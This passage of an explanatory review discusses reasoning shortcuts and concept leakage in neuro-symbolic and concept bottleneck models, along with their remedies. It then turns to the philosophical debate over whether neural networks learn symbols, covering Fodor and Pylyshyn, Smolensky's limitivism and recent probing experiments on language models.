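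Processing digits separately was no longer enough in a second task, where the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A network can then exchange even digits for odd ones, for example by reading 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, because both pairs add up to 12. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had built an earlier version of this task, with the even digits first and the odd digits later.

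The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving videos. The system has to decide which of four actions are safe, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "red light" and "road clear". They tested only DeepProbLog on this task because it was the only one of the three that guaranteed its actions would obey the rules. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

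| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Guessing the digits at random would score about 10. The scores near zero therefore mean that the networks had learned to misread the digits consistently, getting every one wrong.

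Shortcuts explain only part of why the driving score fell below 100. A network trained only to predict the concepts, with full labels, scored 60.3, so about 60 seems to be this network's limit on these data. The shortcuts account for roughly the gap between 39 and 60. Without concept labels, the network often gave many different scenes the same combination of concepts. Some labels were also poor. In many frames, annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

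A shortcut does no harm if the system only has to act correctly under the same rules and in the same conditions, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an engineer installs the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when someone is in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would be equally unreliable, because it would cover only what the network labels as a pedestrian.

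Networks without named concepts can have the same problem. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that part of an ordinary image network could respond to both red lights and pedestrians without distinguishing them. For such networks, the benchmark extracts concepts with a method based on concept activation vectors, then scores them the same way as named ones.

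### Leakage in bottleneck models

Concept labels partly protect a bottleneck model against such misreadings, but a score can match its label and still carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male. Its score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps predict the answer but is unrelated to age.

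In an invented bird model, a single concept score can also carry information about species. Sparrows and wrens both have brown backs, but the encoder gives "brown back" a score of 0.9 for every sparrow and 0.7 for every wren. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the correct concept label for both species, but the head can still tell them apart by using a cut-off of 0.8.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, measures this for each concept as

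leakage = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much knowing the predicted score *ĉ* or the true concept *c* reduces it. In the bird model, the score removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

A simpler test uses only concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. If a model can still predict the answer from their scores, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* extends this idea to all the concepts. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted scores, starting with one concept and adding the rest one at a time. The leakage score averages how much the second classifier outperforms the first, counting only the cases where it does.

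*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on the measure used by *CBM-Bench* and on a similar one for information that two concept scores carry about each other:

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
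| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model gives each concept a whole vector rather than a single score, leaving more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that this design tends to increase leakage. The comparison used only one training run per design, so the small differences may be due to chance. The figures are averages, which can be low even if a few concepts leak a great deal.

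The ECBM's near-zero score is a misleading sign of quality, because this design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores don't have to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the answer the way a bottleneck should.

Leakage measures are uncertain because researchers must estimate how much information leaks from a limited sample. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another measure on artificial data with controlled leakage. The measure detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to make the estimate.

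Leakage makes it harder for people to correct a model. In the bird example, someone might see that a wren's score for "brown back" is 0.7 and raise it to 1 to confirm that the bird has a brown back. The head would then change its answer to "sparrow", although the person had only confirmed something true. One remedy is to pass the head a plain yes or no for each concept. This removes the leakage in the example, but the head can no longer distinguish the two birds.

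That loss of accuracy is the main argument for tolerating some leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs also give the head information from the image that bypasses the concepts, and that using only the concepts can make their answers much worse. The argument is reasonable if the concepts are meant only as a partial explanation, but much weaker if people rely on them to control the model, since the answer may depend on information that nobody has named.

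### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label some of the concepts. In the four-sum example, labels for images of 3 would be enough, because the sums would then fix the values of 2 and 4. The even and odd sums were much harder. The table shows the concept scores from the 2023 experiments of Marconato and colleagues:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
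|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and an entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often. It made the labels much more effective in two of the systems, but it doesn't guarantee by itself that the concepts have the correct meanings, because a network with the wrong meanings can also use every value equally often.

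*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept. New images are then classified by how close they are to these prototypes in the network's activation space. The paper reports that the network learns much better concepts in digit, pattern and driving tasks. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is easier to achieve for digits than for a concept such as "obstacle". Designers can also have a large general-purpose model write the labels, but that model may make mistakes that the network then learns.

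Training on several tasks at once can work very well. Suppose the system in the four-sum example must also output the product of the two digits. The reading with *d* = 2 then computes 2 × 4 as 3 × 3 = 9, and the reading with *d* = 1 computes 2 × 3 as 4 × 1 = 4. Both products are wrong, so only the intended reading is left. In a similar experiment on a few pairs of digits, concept scores were at or near zero when the systems learned only sums, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they learned sums and products together.

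A second task doesn't always help. In their 2025 review, Marconato and colleagues consider a system trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 that must also say whether the first digit is larger. It can still get every answer right while reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. For driving, it isn't obvious which second task would separate all the concepts, and someone would have to collect answers for it.

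Reconstruction, which needs no extra labels, requires a second network to redraw each image from its concept value and information about style, such as the handwriting. This would rule out both shortcuts in the four-sum example, because each gives two different digits the same value. With *d* = 2, the network reads both 2 and 4 as 3, so the value doesn't determine which digit the second network should draw. For the same reason, renaming the concepts after training couldn't repair these shortcuts.

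With the even and odd sums, however, a network can swap digits in pairs (0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9) and keep all ten values distinct. Reconstruction can't rule this out, which is consistent with its failure in the table. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to driving, because the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian separately from a crowded street.

Designers can also change how the rules connect to the network. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and other constraints into a single matrix that the system uses during training. They conclude that the way the rules connect to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts appear.

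### Systems that express doubt about their concepts

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems do this badly. Calibration error measures the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four sums, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 0.69 for the digits but only 0.02 for the sums, so checking calibration on the answers would not reveal the problem with the concepts.

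BEARS, the method in the 2024 study, trains several networks in turn. Each must get the answers right, but training also rewards each new network for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts. In the four-sum example, one network might read 3 as 3, another as 2 and a third as 1, while all of them must read 0 as 0. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence only where the training data allow different readings.

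BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 0.69 to 0.37 on the four sums and from 0.84 to 0.58 on the driving task. On the sums, it was confident only about the label "0". Its uncertainty about "1" is justified even though the sums force the network to read images of 1 correctly, because one of the shortcuts also gives the value 1 to images of 3, so the label "1" could mean either digit.

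Most single networks of this kind treat the concepts as independent, so they cannot represent the same uncertainty by spreading their probabilities without giving some wrong answers. For a pair of images showing 2 and 3, the three readings are (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). A network that gives each reading a probability of one third is always right about the sum. If it instead chooses each digit independently, with equal probability for each of that digit's three values, there are nine equally likely combinations, and only three of them add up to 5.

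An ensemble avoids this problem because each member keeps its two values consistent. It needs more computation as networks are added, though five to ten were enough in these experiments. The 2025 review also describes NeSyDM, a newer method that trains one network to fill in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. NeSyDM matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

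A system's uncertainty doesn't correct its concepts, but it can help people choose which labels to collect. Marconato and colleagues tested this on images of coloured shapes. They started with labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects the system was least certain about. With BEARS, the system identified more than 90 per cent of the concepts correctly after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent when the researchers used DeepProbLog's own uncertainty to choose the objects, the same as when they chose objects at random.

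## How learned representations differ from symbols

The systems in the last case had symbols because their designers supplied them. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a network can learn symbols of its own, or perform as well without them. The argument was originally about the human mind. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe its current form in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, where some people credit language models with human-like capacities and others attribute their success to shallow pattern matching.

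### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. They agreed with connectionists that the mind has internal states that represent the world, but disagreed about how those states are structured. They defended what they called the classical view, that a complex thought is made of parts, as a sentence is made of words, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. They held that connectionist models have neither feature.

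Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from how people know a language. Someone who memorised a phrase book could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who understand "John loves the girl", however, always understand "the girl loves John" too. They called this property systematicity. It belongs to grammar rather than vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

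Systematicity is easy to explain if both sentences consist of the same parts in the same pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase), because anyone who has the parts and the pattern can build either sentence. If each sentence were a single unit, understanding one would not imply understanding the other, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not imply knowing "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same holds for thoughts, so thoughts must have parts too, and the mind must have a "language of thought". They allowed that a network could implement such a language, as circuits implement a program, but argued that the network would then explain the mind's hardware rather than its thinking.

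They put less weight on an older argument, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, because connectionists could deny it. Part of that argument was that adding memory to a conventional computer leaves its program unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes. Transformers weaken this point because they keep a vector for every token, so a longer text uses more memory without changing the weights, at least up to a maximum length.

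### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, treated symbols as a higher-level description of the activations of single units, which he called subsymbols. What a classical theory treats as one symbol is typically a pattern over many subsymbols, and one symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, can result from many small numerical operations. He answered Fodor and Pylyshyn directly in two other papers, and he offered tensor products as a way to give such patterns parts without giving each part its own units.

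Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) posed a dilemma for this reply in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. If a network's processes don't respond to the parts of its representations, the network cannot explain systematicity. If they do, it is at best an implementation of a classical system. Fodor and McLaughlin also doubted that tensor products have parts in the relevant sense. Aydede reports in *Language of Thought* (1997) that they counted one expression as a classical part of another only if the first is present whenever the second is.

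The letter code from the section on word order illustrates Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a part that isn't there cannot cause anything. In one version, C is 3 and the pair CA becomes [4, 2], which contains no 3, although the written string "CA" contains a C. However, half the sum of the two numbers is 3, and network layers routinely compute weighted sums, so a later layer can still respond to the C.

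Aydede thought that both sides had made too much of this. On his account, a system has a language of thought if its representations combine in a regular way and its processes respond to that structure, however the system stores the parts. He thought it was still an open empirical question whether a network could respond to structure without storing the parts separately. The edits to GPT-OSS-20b are good evidence that a network can, since subtracting the vector for one word in one role changed the model's answer as predicted. A defender of symbols could still say that a later layer extracts the word before the model uses it, which would produce an ordinary symbol. The edits can't rule this out because they don't reveal the steps that follow.

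### Three positions

Smolensky distinguished the possible views by asking how a symbolic description of a system relates to a description of its units.

- **Eliminativism** holds that the two have no systematic relation. Any match is a coincidence, and a science of the mind can do without symbols.
- **Implementationalism** holds that the symbolic description is exactly right. A program written in the language Common Lisp, for example, exactly describes what a computer running it does, whatever its circuits are like.
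- **Limitivism**, Smolensky's own view, holds that the symbolic description is approximately right, for reasons that the network's workings explain. It would become exact only in a limit that real networks never reach.

He modeled limitivism on physics. Newton's mechanics is strictly false if quantum theory is true, but it follows from the newer theory as an approximation for large, slow objects, and engineers still rely heavily on it. One of the limits he listed for networks is zero overlap between stored vectors. As the overlap shrinks, concepts in superposition interfere with each other less, which brings them closer to separate entries in a program, which don't interfere at all.

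Smolensky also described a view in which the mind is a symbolic engine that uses a neural network for tasks such as perception. Neuro-symbolic systems such as DeepProbLog have roughly this design.

### Six differences

| | Symbol in a program | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Values | present or absent | usually a matter of degree |
| Storage | one named item | many neurons |
| Combination | parts side by side, each intact | sums and products of vectors |
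| Context | the same item everywhere | may change with wording or layer |
| Editing | exact | approximate |
| Inspection | by reading | by experiment |

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) explains that older expert systems defined a concept by properties that all its members and nothing else have. In a vector space, a concept can instead be a cluster with no sharp edge. Clusters fit some human behaviour better than definitions do. People classify a trout as a fish faster and more reliably than they classify an eel as one, although both meet the definition equally. *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari, 2017) adds that typicality is hard to reconcile with building complex symbols from simple ones. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. The contrast between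 symbols and learned representations isn't absolute. A program can attach a probability to a symbol, and Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week almost as seven separate states, even though its activations could take any value in between.

Symbols and learned representations differ more clearly in how they are stored. A knowledge base has a single entry for "Bird" that an engineer can delete, whereas subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B depends on about 200 neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) connects this spreading with superposition, though a concept can be spread over many neurons even if each neuron has only one clear function.

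A program can combine symbols by storing them side by side, unchanged. Othello-GPT appears to represent its board more like a sum, multiplying each square's vector by the vector for its state and adding all the products together in the same 512 numbers. This is compact, but an imprecise edit to one square can disturb others.

A network may also represent the same concept differently in different contexts. A probe trained to detect truth in affirmative statements did worse than chance on statements containing "not", whereas a logic program uses the same symbol "true" for both. Sensitivity to context can be useful, since "bank" should have a different meaning in a sentence about a river, but it also means that a result from one kind of sentence may not hold for another.

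Edits to a network usually, but not always, have the intended effect. When researchers changed a square in Othello-GPT's activations, they had to repeat the edit in each layer, and the model's predicted moves still contained an average of 0.10 errors. A program with a stored board would need only one edit and make no errors, because its rules compute every consequence of the change.

Anyone can open Stockfish 8's code and read the function called "threats", but finding threats in AlphaZero took probes and thousands of positions. A readable name can still be wrong, as when a network labels a pedestrian as a red light.

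### Testing networks against Fodor's criteria

The differences in the table concern how a system stores its concepts. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), held that what matters is what a system does and why. They started from Fodor's five conditions (1998), which say that concepts must act as causes in the mind, apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, often be learned, and be shared between people. They left out learning, since few would dispute that networks learn, and turned parts of the rest into four tests.

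The researchers used images from 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three pretrained on large collections of pictures and two trained from scratch. Linear probes detected the concepts and identified the classes. To remove a concept, the researchers deleted the direction that best separated its values.

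| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing one property of an image changes the class name accordingly | about 98% correct |
| Types | A probe for "vertical" works on classes it has not seen | about 75% after training on one class per concept, higher with more |
| Modularity | Removing layout leaves shape and outline decodable | mostly passed |
| Causation | Removing layout stops the system from telling layouts apart when it names classes | all five failed |

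The test for types reflects the need for a concept to stay the same throughout an argument. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times. In the grounding test, the pretrained networks were also fairly robust to a misleading colour cue. When 99 per cent of a class's training images had the same colour, the networks still labelled 75 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

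The failed test is the most important one for Fodor's theory. After the researchers removed layout, the system could still tell apart classes that differed only in layout. Removing more directions damaged every concept, including those that should have survived. This may be because the networks represent "dax" as a unit of its own, alongside its parts, and the class names depend on that unit, which would resemble the phrase book. Lovering and Pavlick looked for evidence that the parts come first and the class is built from them. The parts did become decodable in earlier layers than the classes, but until the last layer the probes for parts and for classes mostly made mistakes on different images.

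The researchers acknowledge that the method may also be at fault, because it removes only linear information and they used only the first direction it found. The test also shows little about what the pretrained networks do by themselves, because a probe that the researchers had trained named the classes. In later experiments on Othello-GPT and GPT-OSS-20b, the networks produced the answers themselves, and edits changed those answers as predicted. These results make it unlikely that learned representations generally lack causal effects, though they come from different networks and tasks.

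All the classes here are also lists of properties in which order doesn't matter, so a network could pass every test and still be unable to distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John".

### Familiar words in new positions

Representations with reusable parts should let a network handle new combinations. A person who has never heard the phrase "purple walrus" understands it at once. Yet networks often do badly at this, and McCoy and colleagues cite studies of the problem from 1998 to 2025. The clearest example is Kim and Linzen's experiment, in which networks had to turn English sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject could often handle "the hedgehog loves the girl" but not "the girl loves the hedgehog". Fodor and Pylyshyn said we never find people who understand one such sentence but not the other.

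Training might produce regular codes only for the combinations that appear in the training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, which is in effect a table with one vector per word. Suppose its vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form a regular pattern. If the training text had never included "queen", training would not have moved that word's vector into place.

A transformer is not a table, so the explanation needs a further step. Imagine a network that gives each noun two numbers and uses the first when the noun is a subject and the second when it is an object:

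| Noun | Used as subject | Used as object |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3 |
| dog | 5 | 5 |
| hedgehog (only ever a subject) | 7 | 0.2 |

Nothing in the training data required the last number to change, so it kept its random starting value. Every combination in that data follows one simple rule, so an analysis of those combinations would find a perfectly regular code, even though the network fails on "hedgehog" as an object.

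The networks that fail may also have no regular code. This may be true of some of Li and Webb's small networks, which failed when words swapped roles and showed almost no sign of representing the variables. The evidence for regular codes and the evidence for failure come mostly from different networks. To distinguish the two explanations, one could withhold some combinations while training a network and then run DISCOVER on it. If the code is regular but incomplete, the formula should fit the combinations used in training but not the withheld ones.

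Newer models do much better on related tests. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95 per cent of its ABA and ABB prompts correctly, although they used random word fragments that it had probably never seen in those combinations. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a survey of this debate, notes that language models produce complex grammatical sentences, coherent chains of reasoning and original computer programs, which people had thought required compositional processing. But the hedgehog experiment is hard to repeat on a large language model, because its training text almost certainly includes "hedgehog" as a grammatical object. A good score could therefore come from a general ability to combine words or from having seen nearly every word in every role. The second possibility deserves some weight, since even the grandmaster-level chess transformer dropped to near amateur level when familiar pieces started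 on unfamiliar squares.

### The case for approximate symbols

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues argue that their results favour limitivism. They argue against eliminativism because a formula made of fillers and roles can replace a network's activations with little loss, and edits based on it change the network's answers. They also argue against implementationalism because these edits worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time.

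Their most interesting evidence is that the decoder for complex sentences did better on the formula's output than on the real activations it had trained on (96 against 71 per cent in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b). The letter code shows how this can happen. Suppose the ideal code for CA is [3, 1], a model's actual activations for CA are scattered around that point, and a decoder has learned to round each number to the nearest letter. It will decode [2.4, 1.2] as BA, but will always decode the formula's [3, 1] correctly. The decoder could have learned this rounding only if the real activations cluster around the ideal points, so the ideal code is in some sense present in the model even though the model never produces it exactly.

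McCoy and colleagues think the scatter may help networks combine strict rules with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. We can't tell from the decoder's score whether they are right, because the decoder only had to write out the sentence. Information that doesn't help with that task may still help the language model predict what comes next.

### Replies from the other two sides

The best reply for defenders of symbols is that imperfect performance doesn't show that the underlying system is imperfectly symbolic. In a commentary on Smolensky's article, Woodfield and Morton argued that the brain might contain a symbolic system even though people usually fall short of its ideal description. With DISCOVER, an edit can also fail because the researchers' formula slightly misdescribes the model's code, so the missing 9.7 per cent combines the model's deviations with errors in the analysis.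 Even in digital computers, circuits carry continuous voltages that are never exactly right, but each step restores them to a clear 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. If later layers of a network do the same, the scatter in one layer would matter no more than a slightly low voltage. Something like this happened in the weekday experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, where small movements away from a day's representation in an early layer hardly changed the output.

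Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Smolensky's strict definition requires an implementation to guarantee that the symbolic description is exactly right, and language models don't meet that standard on present evidence. Aydede's definition requires only regular structure that affects processing, which GPT-OSS-20b probably has on most of the six tasks.

Eliminativists can reply that the tasks were chosen from the areas where symbols work best. A short program could do any of them perfectly, and the researchers supplied the roles. On this view, symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading", a phrase McCoy and colleagues quote from McClelland and colleagues (2010). In ordinary language models, the formula sometimes accounted for only about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the unexplained variation may matter far more in a conversation than in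 a syllogism. A theory can also predict well and be wrong about what exists. In the 1820s, Sadi Carnot worked out basic limits on steam engines while treating heat as a fluid called caloric. Physicists later kept his results but rejected the idea that heat is a fluid.

Whether symbols in networks are more like Newton's mechanics or more like caloric depends on whether anyone can derive them from how networks work. Smolensky's own principle requires this derivation, but DISCOVER doesn't provide it, because it describes activations without explaining how attention heads and neurons produce them. Still, the edits are hard to explain as a coincidence, so I think the evidence counts more clearly against eliminativism, at least for these tasks, than against implementationalism.

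Limitivism would be easier to test if it specified a limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. If it involves network size, the edits that fail in GPT-OSS-20b should fail less often in a larger model of the same design.
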